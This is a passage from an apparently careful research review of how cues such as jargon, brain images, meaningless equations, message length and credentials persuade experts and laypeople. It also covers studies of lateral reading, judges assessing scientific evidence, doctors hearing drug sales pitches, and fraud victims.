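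Other researchers have repeated the experiment many times. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, ran it five times and pooled their results with the original ones. Neuroscience raised ratings of circular explanations by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale, and the true figure is probably between 0.23 and 0.57. Väth and colleagues cite a later meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants, which found a mild effect among laypeople. The effect was stronger for people's satisfaction than for jury verdicts or how convincing people found the material, which is a reason not to treat satisfaction as persuasion.

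Väth and colleagues also ran their own online study, in which 430 people at six levels of expertise rated explanations from −3 to +3. Irrelevant neuroscience raised the ratings of people with little expertise. This effect shrank as expertise increased, and the experts rated circular explanations lower when they contained neuroscience.

Expertise protected people from the neuroscience cue but did not clearly improve their ability to tell good explanations from circular ones (their discrimination, in signal detection terms). Across all participants, good explanations had an average rating of 0.89 and circular ones 0.20, and Väth and colleagues found no reliable sign that this difference grew with expertise. Some academics with years of experience gave circular explanations two or three points out of three.

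The sample included only 84 people with a doctorate or an academic post in neuroscience or a related field, so it could have missed a moderate improvement. *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?* (2019), which recruited 580 people with graduate training in six sciences or philosophy, offers some evidence of one. Väth and colleagues report that experts in that study rated good explanations 1.53 on average and bad ones −0.66, a gap three times as large as in their own data, though individual ratings varied considerably.

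The effect may also be weaker than the early studies suggested, at least for some kinds of jargon. Researchers have found that people prefer explanations that refer to a more basic science, such as an explanation of something biological that includes irrelevant chemistry. Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, tried to reproduce this in three preregistered experiments, some with the original materials, and failed each time. They suggest that the effect might be changing over time. That is hard to reconcile with the experiments by Cruz and Lombrozo, who collected their data in 2023 and 2024 and found a clear effect of jargon on circular explanations. But they tested a different kind of jargon, and readers may have made different assumptions about what it could explain, so we shouldn't expect all impressive-sounding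 science to persuade all readers.

### Pictures of brains

A claim about brain images has held up much less well. In 2008, David McCabe and Alan Castel gave people a news article arguing that brain scans can detect lies. Adding a picture of a brain slightly increased agreement with the article's conclusion, by 0.26 points on a scale from 1 to 4. The finding soon drew nearly 40 citations a year, and Michael and colleagues show how some academics exaggerated it. For example, an article in an education journal said that brain images make "both educators and scientists" more likely to believe statements, but McCabe and Castel had not reported this.

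Michael and colleagues wanted to build on the finding but couldn't reproduce it reliably. They ran ten experiments in total, with 1,971 people. Combined with the original data, these gave an effect of 0.07 points, or about 2% of the scale, with zero at the edge of the plausible range. Age and education made no difference.

Words about the brain therefore seem to influence people more than pictures of it. Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) found the same in one of four experiments with a total of 385 students. Irrelevant neuroscience text made explanations seem better, and adding a brain scan to the text had no further effect. Michael and colleagues speculate that pictures may add little because an image of the frontal lobes means nothing to people who can't connect it to anything they know. They also suggest that the article their participants read said so much about brain scans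 that anyone likely to be impressed had already been impressed by the text.

They used only one article, so a picture might still matter with others. For years, researchers in law, medicine and education repeated a striking claim about how easily people are persuaded, though nobody had published a replication.

### An equation that means nothing

The mathematician Kimmo Eriksson moved into social science in mid-career and came to suspect that researchers there were too impressed by mathematics. He tested this in *The nonsense math effect* (2012) on 200 Americans with postgraduate degrees. Each read the abstracts of two published papers, one about food-sharing among islanders in the Torres Strait and the other about how a criminal record affects job applications, and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100.

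Eriksson added a sentence from an unrelated paper on reaction times to one of the two abstracts, chosen at random. The sentence presented an equation as a mathematical model "to describe sequential effects". Neither abstract otherwise mentioned sequential effects or anything the symbols could have stood for.

On average, people rated an abstract 4.7 points higher when it contained the equation. The table groups them by the field of their degree. The last column gives 95% confidence intervals, which show roughly how far each average could be from the true figure. They are calculated from Eriksson's published means and standard deviations.

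| Field of degree | People | Average advantage for the abstract with the equation | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 | −6 to 3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | −6 to 12 |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | 6.6 | 2 to 11 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 | 5 to 22 |

The 69 people with technical degrees were not impressed. There is fair evidence that they responded differently from the humanities and social science group, since the two results differ by more than chance would easily produce. Eriksson also reports no effect among people with medical degrees, but 16 people are too few to show that. Their results are compatible with no effect at all and also with a larger effect than in the humanities and social science group.

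Both abstracts came from the social sciences, so the people with technical degrees were mostly judging work outside their field, yet they resisted the equation. Those with degrees in the humanities or social science were on average closer to the subject, but the equation raised their ratings. Knowledge of the kind of cue on the page, in this case an equation, seems to have protected people whatever the topic. An engineer should therefore be hard to impress with a meaningless formula about spinal load, but this result is not evidence of how the same engineer would respond to a meaningless diagnosis in Latin.

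General experience of reading research didn't reduce the equation's effect, which was at least as large on people who had read more than 100 research reports as on those who had read between 10 and 100. Experienced readers have probably learned that good papers often contain mathematics they can't follow, but that experience wouldn't teach them to tell a relevant equation from an irrelevant one.

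Eriksson is cautious about the cause because people choose their degrees, and those who study science may already differ from those who study literature in ways that affect the result. He did not test participants' mathematical ability. They were online workers who reported their own qualifications, and only 12% had doctorates. They earned 50 cents for about five minutes' work, whereas a reviewer with a week to spend on a paper might stop and ask what the symbols meant.

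### Longer messages

A longer message may contain more evidence, so length is a sensible cue up to a point. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* lists earlier findings that people prefer longer explanations and like an explanation more when it includes a label with no content. To test whether length persuades by itself, researchers have to make a message longer without adding information.

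Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, studied 120 psychology students. In the first session, the students had two minutes to list facts they believed about preserving the environment and another two to list things they had done to preserve it. Wood and colleagues used the total to measure how much relevant information each student could recall.

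One to two weeks later, the students read an interview in which a biology student gave three arguments against strong environmental protection. Each argument had a long version of about 160 words and a short version of about 70 or 80, with essentially the same information in both. The arguments also varied in strength. Strong ones cited evidence from sources such as the Wall Street Journal, while a weak one might rely on the opinion of a friend's father who sat on the board of a car company.

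Students rated their opinions from 1 (very favourable to preservation) to 15 (very unfavourable). They started at an average of 2.2, so higher numbers in the table mean the interview persuaded them more. The figures are simple averages of the published group means.

| Facts and actions listed | After long messages | After short messages | After strong arguments | After weak arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
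| Fewer than 4 | 5.4 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| 4 to 6 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| More than 6 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 2.8 |

Students who had listed little were more persuaded by long messages than by short ones, and the quality of the arguments made no reliable difference. Students who had listed a lot were more persuaded by strong arguments than by weak ones, and length hardly mattered.

The students who had listed little could still tell strong arguments from weak ones. When Wood and colleagues later asked how sound the message was, these students rated the strong arguments about 10.5 out of 15 and the weak ones about 6.4, much as everyone else did. Yet their opinions had not reflected this difference. It seems they could evaluate the arguments when asked but did not do so while forming an opinion. Readers who miss errors they know enough to catch have a similar problem.

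The evidence on length is weaker than the table suggests. Length had a significant effect among the students who had listed least and no significant effect among the others, but the difference between the groups was not itself significant. There is still a real chance that length works about equally well on everyone.

The measure of knowledge is also doubtful. Wood and colleagues counted the facts and actions that students listed without checking whether they were true, and the actions predicted opinion change better than the facts did. Students who recycle, campaign and pick up litter are committed to the environment as well as informed about it, and that commitment alone may make them resist a long message. The strong arguments were also strong partly because they named respected sources, so the well-informed students may have been responding to a cue too, the reputation of those sources.

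In the jargon experiments, length probably contributed to the effect but didn't explain all of it. Adding jargon to a circular explanation made it longer and raised satisfaction by 0.68 points, while replacing plain words with jargon still raised it by 0.40. Later research on conversations with AI systems has examined a related measure, the number of checkable factual claims in a message. Wood and colleagues held the information nearly constant and varied only the wording, so their results concern padding rather than new facts.

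### Credentials

Jargon made Cruz and Lombrozo's participants think the source was more expert, and Wood and colleagues found that readers thought the biology student was more expert when he spoke longer. A speaker can therefore gain some apparent authority through jargon or length without claiming any, as well as directly through credentials.

In Cooper and colleagues' mock trial, credentials helped a witness only when the testimony was complex. Each condition had only about 13 or 14 jurors, so a difference smaller than roughly 0.8 standard deviations would not have been statistically significant. The study could detect a large effect, but it can't rule out a moderate one when testimony was simple.

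Still, credentials had the most influence when listeners had the most trouble judging whether the witness deserved them. A witness who wants to be believed because of a title therefore has a reason to make the testimony harder to follow, which is a problem for courts and anyone else who hires experts.

In the most famous demonstration, in 1973, Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly hired an actor to lecture to professionals as Dr Myron L. Fox, supposedly an authority on applying mathematics to human behaviour. Improbable Research's *The Legendary Dr Fox Lecture* (2011) reports that his subject was "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education". According to the statistics magazine Significance, he took phrases from a Scientific American article on game theory, without keeping their meaning, and mixed them with references to unrelated subjects.

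The listeners were psychiatrists and psychologists at a training conference. They asked many questions, were satisfied with the replies and gave the lecture high marks on a questionnaire. According to Significance, nobody suspected anything. They were highly educated and listened closely to people for a living, but game theory was outside their field.

The demonstration combined a title, technical language, a confident manner and a lot of humour, so it can't show which of them led to the high ratings. It also had no comparison lecture, such as an equally charming one that made sense or the same nonsense from a dull speaker, so we can't tell how much the lack of content lowered Dr Fox's ratings. Polite people at a conference may give high ratings to anyone who entertains them.

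Later researchers supplied some of the missing comparisons by varying a lecture's content and the liveliness of its delivery separately. Philip Abrami, Les Leventhal and Raymond Perry reviewed these experiments in 1982. Lively delivery had a large effect on students' ratings of a lecture but a small effect on how much they learned. Content affected learning more than ratings. In 2014, Eyal Peer and Elisha Babad repeated the Dr Fox study with students, who enjoyed the lecture as the original audience had. But when asked directly whether they had learned anything, the students tended to say no.

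That makes the original result less alarming. People may have given Dr Fox high marks because they enjoyed the lecture, without believing that they now understood game theory. But no one in a room of professionals saw through him, and that is harder to dismiss. They may have noticed that they weren't following and blamed themselves, which would be reasonable for psychiatrists listening to mathematics. The same reaction would protect any speaker who talked nonsense in a field the audience did not know.

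### Warnings about false authority

In *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability* (2002), Brad Sagarin, Robert Cialdini and colleagues trained participants to ask whether the authority figure in an advertisement had real expertise in the product. The training made advertisements with irrelevant authorities less persuasive and advertisements with genuine ones more persuasive. A general warning to distrust advertising would not have helped participants tell the two apart. In a further study, the training worked best when the researchers first showed participants that an advertisement had just fooled them. Participants who only heard that anyone can be deceived could still assume that it happened to other people.

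Experts outside their field may need that demonstration more than most people, because they have good reason to think they are hard to fool at work. But the training relied on judgements that ordinary people can make, such as whether an actor knows anything about investments. It would help the engineer notice that a back-pain treatment's main advocate is a dentist, but not that a spinal surgeon has misread the trials.

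Inoculation takes a similar approach with a written warning, which describes a misleading tactic and refutes an example of it before people encounter the tactic themselves. In *Inoculation discourages consumption of news from unreliable sources*, Chun, Durbin and colleagues tested a warning about "fake experts", people presented as knowledgeable on a topic in which they lack real expertise. Half of the 3,007 American participants read how the tobacco industry had used fake experts to dispute the dangers of smoking, and how others now use them in debates about climate change and genetically modified food. The rest read about an airline instead.

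Everyone then saw true headlines that cited relevant experts and false ones that cited people such as science graduates or a farmer. When asked to pick one climate headline to read, 73% of the inoculated group chose a reliable one, compared with 64% of the others. For headlines about modified food, the figures were 61% and 57%. The warning made people less willing to click on each of the fake-expert headlines and less likely to believe them, but had little effect on how they responded to most of the reliable ones.

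The warning did lower belief in one true claim, which said that 90 Nobel laureates in physics, chemistry and medicine considered modified food safe. Chun and colleagues suggest that readers took the laureates for fake experts. That suspicion was reasonable. By Ballantyne's standard, a physicist with a Nobel Prize who pronounces on crop safety may well be trespassing, and the warning had told people to look out for that. Every true claim came from suitable or at least eminent experts, and every false claim came from unsuitable ones, so the experiment can't show whether people had learned to spot bad experts or bad claims.

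The warning was less useful once people had read a whole misleading article. Participants read a petition in which large numbers of scientists and other professionals appeared to dispute the consensus on one of the two topics, and their beliefs about that topic became less accurate by about 0.1 points on a four-point scale. The loss of accuracy was around 40% smaller among inoculated people, but with effects this small the difference could be chance.

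Earlier results were also mixed. John Cook and colleagues, who designed the original warning in 2017, found that it protected Americans with strong free-market views from misinformation about climate change. A German replication found only a small effect, among some free-market supporters. Chun and colleagues note that Germans disagree less about climate change, which may have left little room for improvement.

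Pointing out that a particular speaker lacks expertise may work better than a general warning. *Discrediting Health Disinformation Sources* (Swire-Thompson, Kilgallen and colleagues, 2024) describes three experiments in which 1,568 people read about a seemingly reputable source of false claims about cancer or vaccines. Telling readers that the source had little relevant expertise reduced belief in the claims at least as much as correcting the claims did. In the vaccine experiment, this was the only method whose effect on belief lasted a week, though only among people already vaccinated.

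This is encouraging for outsiders, because checking what someone is qualified in takes much less knowledge than checking what they say. But the remark also persuades through a cue, so a persuader could use it to discredit an outsider whose criticism is correct. The reported results concern belief in false claims, so they don't show whether the same remark would have turned readers against a true claim from an unqualified source.

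## Studies of historians, judges and doctors at work

Some professionals check who is behind a claim as part of their job. Historians ask who wrote a document and why, judges decide which experts a jury may hear, and doctors decide whether to believe a company's account of its own drug. Researchers have studied how all three handle material at or beyond the edge of their training.

### Historians on unfamiliar websites

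In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched 10 historians with doctorates, 10 professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates judge live websites. Participants could open any page, and they said what they were thinking as they worked.

Historians should be good at judging sources. Wineburg and McGrew cite a study in which mathematicians deliberately ignored a paper's author as a distraction, while historians speculated about who the author was and what that person represented. An engineer's training may be closer to a mathematician's.

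In one task, participants had five minutes to evaluate an article on minimumwage.com. It argued that raising American wages to Danish levels would make food dearer and jobs scarcer. The site described itself as a project of the Employment Policies Institute, which claimed to sponsor nonpartisan research. In fact, a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels, Berman and Company, had created both, and neither website disclosed this. One fact-checker found out as follows:

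1. She looked at the article for six seconds, then opened the site's "About" page and saw the institute's name.
2. She opened the institute's website in a new tab, read its description of itself and remarked, "This is profoundly not helpful."
3. Just over half a minute into the task, she searched for the institute's name. She skipped the first four results and opened an entry on the reference site SourceWatch, where she read that a PR firm had created the institute as a front group.
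4. She followed the entry's citation to a National Public Radio story. There she found a New York Times reporter's account of visiting the institute and seeing no evidence that it had an office.
5. After a little over two minutes, she went back to the original article, knowing that it served somebody's agenda.

Wineburg and McGrew use the term "lateral reading" for leaving a page to see what others say about it. They contrast it with vertical reading, which means staying on the page and judging it by its appearance and content. Participants who hadn't found the institute after five minutes got up to three more minutes and a hint that someone else paid for the site.

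| Result | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the institute without a hint | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 5 of 25 |
| Average time to find the institute | 51 seconds | 3 min 40 s | 5 min 18 s |
| Traced the site to Berman | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 25 |
| Average time for those who did | 3 min 25 s | 6 min | 6 min 59 s |

With only ten people in each group, a gap as wide as ten to six would occur by chance about 9% of the time even if fact-checkers and historians were equally good at tracing the site to Berman. The gap before the hint, ten to four, would occur only about 1% of the time. The time limit also put slow readers at a disadvantage, and Wineburg and McGrew accept that people would have reached better conclusions with an hour per task. They chose short limits because people rarely spend long on a website.

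The fact-checkers probably did better than the historians because evaluating websites was their own field. They knew which outlets leaned left or right, and that a high position in search results doesn't make a page reliable. They were also younger, with an average age of 34 compared with 47 for the historians, but growing up with the internet doesn't explain the results, because the students were 18 or 19 and did worst.

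### Why the historians' habits failed

In another task, participants read an article about bullying on the website of each of two medical organisations with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members and publishes the field's leading journal. The American College of Pediatricians has an estimated 200 to 500 members and broke away in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. In its article, the College advised schools against programmes that focus on particular groups of pupils and didn't mention that gay pupils are more likely to be bullied.

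All the fact-checkers judged the Academy more reliable. Five of the historians wouldn't clearly choose between the two, and 60% of the students preferred the College. Fact-checkers averaged 2 on a 0-to-2 scale for the quality of their conclusions about the College, while historians averaged 0.7 and students 0.16. The fact-checkers also had perfect scores for the Academy, so their advantage was better discrimination, in signal detection terms, rather than suspicion of everything.

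Seven historians commented on the College article's references, and several said these made them trust it more. Six of the ten references were to refereed journals, but the others included two Yahoo blogs and an online dictionary. References are a useful cue in the historians' own reading because editors and reviewers have usually done much of the checking before a journal article is published, whereas anyone can put a reference list on a website.

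The historians' preference for original documents could also slow them down. In a third task, participants had five minutes to find out who had paid the legal costs of nine California pupils suing over teachers' job security. One historian spent nearly three of those minutes reading a court document that never mentioned the funder, the entrepreneur David Welch. A historian writing about the lawsuit might well start with that document, but participants could have found the funder faster in a newspaper report.

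Students were slightly quicker than fact-checkers to find Welch's name, but they often took it from partisan websites without checking it elsewhere. Fact-checkers read through the search results before clicking on any, a habit Wineburg and McGrew call click restraint. Scored from 0 to 4 on finding and verifying the answer, fact-checkers averaged 3.6, historians 2.4 and students 2.3.

Historians seem to do better when the question is closer to their field. In *Internet or Archive*, McGrew describes how fact-checkers, historians and students researched a disputed historical claim online. The fact-checkers and historians both found efficient ways to get reliable information.

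The American College of Pediatricians (2023) objects that the website study was biased and had not been peer reviewed. It adds that the two groups who scrutinised the articles reached different conclusions from the group who ignored the text and looked for opinions online. The College has an obvious interest here, and Wineburg and McGrew published a shorter version in the journal Teachers College Record in 2019. But part of the objection is fair, because the scores measured whether participants understood what kind of organisation the College was, not whether its advice on bullying was sound. Lateral readers also depend on the accuracy of the sites they consult, much as Levy argues that people with bad starting sources end up worse off. The minimum-wage task avoids this difficulty, because who runs a website is a matter of fact.

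Wineburg told Stanford News, in *Stanford scholars observe 'experts' to see how they evaluate the credibility*, that the participants were "the opposite of a random sample", because the researchers had looked for people they expected to do well. Choosing participants this way makes sense for finding techniques worth teaching, but it gives a poor estimate of how many historians fall for misleading websites. Two of the ten historians worked much like the fact-checkers, but even if the ten had been a random sample, the true proportion of such historians could have been anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

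### Teaching lateral reading

*Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) tested a course in checking sources on 230 first-year students at an American university. Four instructors each taught the course to some classes and ordinary civics to others. The trained students had six class sessions on checking sources, plus online homework. All the students then judged four items, such as a photograph or a medical article, some trustworthy and some not.

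Trained students searched beyond the page and reached the right conclusion on an average of 1.07 of the four items, compared with 0.03 for students without the training. Their respective success rates were 44% and 1% on fake-news items, and 24% and 0% on science and medical items. After the researchers adjusted for other differences, including how much homework students had attempted, trained students had 5.7 times the odds of a higher score, with a plausible range from 2.3 to 13.7.

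These figures probably overstate how much the course helped. Only students who described a search got full marks, so someone who recognised a bogus cancer cure from general knowledge got little credit. The comparison therefore shows mainly that students used the method they had learned, and is weaker evidence that they became much better at telling good information from bad.

A trial in high schools had similar results. Andrews (2022), in *It doesn’t take long to learn how to spot misinformation online*, reports that about 500 students took either their usual government course or one that included six 50-minute lessons on evaluating websites. Students who took the lessons doubled their scores on a test of spotting dubious sites but still earned only half the available points. According to *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, the researchers' summary of the trial, they assigned groups of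 students to the lessons at random, which makes the trial stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison.

*Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) combined 64 controlled experiments on teaching people to assess sources. The average benefit was 0.42 standard deviations, enough to put a typical trained person ahead of about 66% of untrained people. Lateral reading had the largest effects of the four approaches compared, and training worked better with graduates than with other groups. These results are encouraging for professionals, but they don't show how mid-career engineers or historians would respond.

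Results varied widely between experiments. Fendt and colleagues estimate that the effect in a new setting could be anywhere from −0.33 to 1.17. If the effects follow a bell curve, training would have no effect or do slight harm in about one setting in seven.

The benefits may also be short-lived. Uppsala University's *Source criticism in school requires more than isolated interventions* (2025) reports that, in a study of 459 Swedish students, short lessons had no long-term effect on telling credible news from misleading news. In *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions*, researchers randomly assigned 2,666 German adults to learn lateral reading, learn to search for evidence about specific claims, or join a control group. Both kinds of training brought small improvements, some of which could have been chance. Two weeks later, the researchers no longer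 found a reliable difference between the groups, but all the groups had improved, so the trained participants hadn't necessarily forgotten what they learned.

### When searching makes things worse

Telling people to look a claim up can backfire. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which people who searched online to evaluate false news stories became more likely to believe them.

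One historian in Wineburg and McGrew's study tried to read laterally, but she typed "minimum wage.com" into the search engine without adding a word such as "funding", and got a whole page of results from the organisation she was trying to investigate. Adding "conservative?" didn't help, so she returned to the site and started evaluating its research. If an engineer searches for the brand name of a back-pain treatment, the results may likewise come mostly from clinics that sell it, and several pages that repeat one company's claims can look like independent agreement.

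*Query Smarter, Trust Better* (2025), which re-examined the data from Aslett and colleagues, found that how people searched mattered more to their trust in a false article than whether they searched. Searching helped in at least one other study, *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, in which 104 people rated misleading videos before and after looking for information online. Their average rating of the videos' credibility fell from 2.2 to 1.9. But their ratings were low to begin with, and people who already doubt a claim may search in ways more likely to turn up criticism.

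Lateral reading would still help the engineer less than it helped the fact-checkers. He or she could learn from it that a clinic had paid for the trials, but not whether the researchers had chosen their patients fairly, unless a competent critic had already examined this and published the answer.

### Judges as gatekeepers of science

A historian can put off judging a website, but American judges often have to rule on science they never studied. In 1993, the Supreme Court's decision in Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals made federal judges responsible for deciding whether scientific evidence is reliable enough for a jury to hear. The Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, an article by the psychologist M. B. Kovera, lists four of the Court's criteria:

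- **Falsifiability:** whether some possible observation could show the theory to be wrong.
- **Error rate:** how often the method gives a wrong answer.
- **Peer review:** whether other scientists examined the research before publication.
- **General acceptance:** whether the relevant scientific community accepts the science.

The law requires judges to decide whether scientific evidence is sound enough to admit, though Ballantyne would probably count much of this work as trespassing. In *Asking the gatekeepers* (2001), Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of 400 state judges. The judges overwhelmingly supported this role, including those in states that used a different standard for admitting evidence. However, only 5% clearly understood falsifiability and 4% clearly understood error rates.

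A judge who hears only that a forensic test is "99% accurate" could easily overestimate how much a match proves. If the test wrongly declares a match for 1% of innocent people, police who test 1,000 innocent people should expect about ten false matches. A match alone would therefore be weak evidence against any one of them.

The survey drew its sample carefully and most judges responded, so it is better evidence about judges than a study of ten historians is about historians. Its main limitation is that it tested whether judges could explain scientific ideas. Some people can use an idea they explain badly, and judges can learn about a method from the lawyers in a case. The survey is also 25 years old.

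Judges gave the most weight to a method's general acceptance, which lets them rely on scientists who can evaluate it. But practitioners may generally accept a method that outsiders would reject, which is the problem Noah Smith raised about experts who certify themselves.

### Whether judges noticed flawed studies

In *The effects of peer review and evidence quality on judge evaluations*, Kovera and McAuliff (2000) had judges read about a social psychologist who wanted to testify in a workplace harassment case about her study of how sexually suggestive material affects men's behaviour towards women. The judges were Florida state judges, according to Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors*.

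The researchers gave different judges different versions of the study. One version was sound, and the others had one of these flaws:

- **No control group:** the psychologist had no comparison group, such as men who hadn't seen the material.
- **A confound:** something else differed between the groups and could have caused the result, for example if the men who saw the material also met a different woman afterwards.
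- **Possible experimenter bias:** the psychologist's expectations could have affected the result, for example if the people rating the men's behaviour knew who had seen the material.

The descriptions also varied in whether a peer-reviewed journal had published the study. Neither the flaws nor peer review affected the judges' decisions, and 17% of judges would have admitted the testimony whatever the quality of the study. The judges would have kept out the sound study as readily as the flawed ones, so the low figure is not evidence of healthy caution. If they admitted exactly 17% of both, their *d*′ would be 0 (no discrimination) and their *c* about +0.95 (a strong tendency to say no).

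Judges may have rejected the testimony for reasons unrelated to the research, such as doubting that it was relevant to the case, so their ratings of the study are more informative about how well they judged the research. Judges with scientific training rated the sound study higher than untrained judges did, and rated the study with a confound lower. But training made no difference to their ratings of the studies with no control group or with possible experimenter bias.

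So an engineer's scientific training may not guarantee that they would notice a badly designed medical trial. However, the judges in the experiment weren't randomly assigned to scientific training, so those who had it may have differed in other ways too.

Kovera's article for the Association for Psychological Science describes a later experiment with a similar result, in which judges were about as willing to admit a psychologist's testimony based on an unreliable intelligence test as testimony based on a reliable one. Lawyers were no better at spotting weak research. They questioned the design of the valid harassment study as often as that of the flawed versions, and 95% said they would ask the judge to exclude the testimony whatever its quality. Lawyers are supposed to oppose the other side's evidence, so the 95% figure doesn't show that they misjudged the study.

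Court records suggest lawyers challenge evidence much less often in practice. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Verdict Is In* (2020) reports that lawyers challenged evidence from psychological assessments in only about 5% of the cases researchers reviewed, and that about a third of those challenges succeeded. So judges limited or excluded the evidence in fewer than one case in fifty. The records cover many kinds of assessment and the experiment used one invented study, but the contrast is a reason to be wary of what professionals say they would do.

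In a more recent survey of judges by CSAFE (2025), a research centre for forensic statistics, those who reported more training in forensic science also said they excluded a higher percentage of evidence. This doesn't show that they excluded the right evidence, since a judge who became more suspicious of all evidence would also exclude more of it. Judges already interested in bad forensic science may also seek out more training.

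The judges in the survey seemed to know something about forensic methods. They considered DNA evidence the most reliable, and bite marks and shoe prints the least. They underestimated the error rates of most methods, but by much less than laypeople and lawyers did, and by less than some forensic practitioners did. People who use a method every day may have a stake in believing that it works, which could lead them to underestimate how often it fails.

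When judges admit weak science, courts rely on cross-examination and opposing experts to expose it. Kovera reports that a scientifically informed cross-examination helped mock jurors recognise a missing control group, but not an unreliable psychological test. An opposing expert usually made jurors doubt both experts. One exception was an expert who used a visual demonstration to show jurors each flaw and how it undermined the conclusion.

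### Doctors and drug sales representatives

Evaluating a new drug takes doctors partly outside their own field, even though they know the disease and the patients. To decide whether the drug works better than its rivals, they also have to appraise clinical trials, and treating patients gives them limited practice at this. Suppose a drug seriously harms one patient in 1,000. A doctor who prescribes it to 100 patients has about a 90% chance of never seeing a case, and may honestly conclude from experience that the drug is safe. Sales representatives also persuade people for a living, and medical skill doesn't protect doctors against that.

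In *The Accuracy of Drug Information From Pharmaceutical Sales Representatives*, Ziegler, Lew and Singer (1995) analysed 13 presentations at a university teaching hospital. They counted a statement as false if it contradicted a standard drug reference book or the representative's own materials, and found 12 of the 106 statements false.

| Kind of statement | Number | False |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable to the promoted drug | 51 | 12 |
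| Other statements about the promoted drug | 40 | 0 |
| About competitors' drugs | 15 | 0 |

All 12 errors made the promoted drug look better, so they were probably not random. But most of the selling relied on true statements. Everything the representatives said about competing drugs was accurate, and none of it was favourable. A doctor could confirm every statement about a rival drug and still form an unfairly low opinion of it.

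Ziegler and colleagues then surveyed 27 doctors who had attended. Only seven remembered hearing any false statement, while ten said information from representatives influenced their prescribing. The survey gives only a rough idea of how many errors doctors miss. With so few doctors, the true share who would remember a false statement could be anywhere from about 11% to 46%. Some may also have noticed an error and forgotten it, or attended a presentation that contained none.

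Omissions are harder to detect than lies. Mintzes (1998) reviewed research from Finland, the United States, Australia and France. In all four countries, drug company representatives almost always told doctors what a drug was for but usually left out safety information, such as side effects and reasons not to prescribe it. To notice an omission, a doctor has to know what the representative should have said. That is difficult when the drug is new and the representative is the doctor's main source of information about it.

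Therapeutics Initiative's *Is prescribing information from sales representatives balanced?* (2014) reports that Canadian doctors commonly say they take such information "with a grain of salt". But a doctor who disbelieved every favourable statement in the presentations that Ziegler and colleagues analysed would have rejected 39 true ones along with all 12 false ones, and still wouldn't have learned about any side effects the representative left out. Looking up the drug in the reference book, the medical equivalent of lateral reading, would have worked better. Unlike the engineer, doctors have the training to understand what they find there.

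Doctors who believe that drug promotion doesn't affect them may see little need to check its claims. In *Of principles and pens*, Steinman and colleagues (2001) surveyed 117 doctors in the first two years of a hospital training programme, and 105 replied. Of these, 61% said that promotion did not influence their own prescribing, but only 16% thought that other doctors were similarly unaffected.

The survey didn't compare doctors' answers with their prescriptions, so some of the 61% may have been right about themselves. But if most doctors were immune, far more than 16% should have thought so of their colleagues. Many were probably underestimating the influence on themselves or exaggerating the influence on others. Other answers suggest that the doctors' principles were a poor guide to their behaviour. All 13 who thought it wrong to accept free conference lunches had accepted them, and all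 18 who objected to free pens had accepted pens.

These studies do not show how much promotion changes what doctors prescribe. The ten doctors who told Ziegler and colleagues that it influenced them may have overestimated or underestimated its effect. Prescription records could also mislead, because representatives may choose to visit doctors who already like their products. To test whether the visits themselves change prescribing, researchers would need to compare similar doctors whose contact with representatives changed for an unrelated reason, such as a new hospital policy.

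More than two thirds of the doctors in Steinman's survey agreed that it was appropriate for hospitals to set rules on dealings with drug companies. An advantage of such rules is that they also apply to doctors who are sure they don't need them.

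## Surveys of fraud victims and cases of deceived scientists

Fraud victims lose their own money, whereas a doctor who believes a misleading sales pitch risks a patient's health. Fraud is also a clear case of manipulation, because the person making the offer knows it is false. Researchers have asked victims what they knew beforehand and how they came to believe the offer. The answers come only from people who realised they had been cheated and were willing to say so.

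### Victims who knew the subject

Psychologists at the University of Exeter wrote *The psychology of scams* (2009) for the Office of Fair Trading, then Britain's consumer regulator. The report claims that scam victims often know more than average about the subject of the scam, and that they report putting more thought into the offer than people who don't fall for it. The psychologists ran four studies, some of which are much more relevant to these claims than others.

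| Study | What the researchers did | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | Spoke to 30 people and analysed the 25 who had lost money | Some victims trusted an offer because they knew the subject |
| Scam materials | Counted words and ideas in 583 letters, emails and web pages | Scammers relied most on looking official and promising large rewards |
| Questionnaires | Compared victims with non-victims among 219 people | Victims reported more effort in considering offers |
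| Imitation scam | Posted 10,000 mock prize-draw letters | People who had responded to a scam before were more interested |

The claim about knowledge rests mainly on the interviews. One victim had dealt with London stockbrokers and assumed the scammer would be no different. Another had worked for years in the industry a bogus investment involved. Both knew what a genuine offer looked like, which is what scammers copy, but they knew much less about how fraud works.

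However, the psychologists did not test what these victims knew or interview a matching group of people who had turned down the same offers. The interviews therefore show that knowledge can contribute to a mistake, but not that victims know more than average. One of the questionnaires asked people how much they knew about the scam's topic, but none of the scales the psychologists used to compare victims with non-victims measured knowledge separately.

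The claim about effort comes from the questionnaires. A volunteer panel returned 103 usable questionnaires, and households in two Somerset towns returned 116. Only about 35 of the respondents had fallen for a scam or nearly done so. They agreed more than the others with statements such as that they read such offers thoroughly or enjoyed the challenge of working out whether an offer was real. The Somerset households' answers to the effort questions were also inconsistent with one another, so the questions may not all have measured the same thing in that group.

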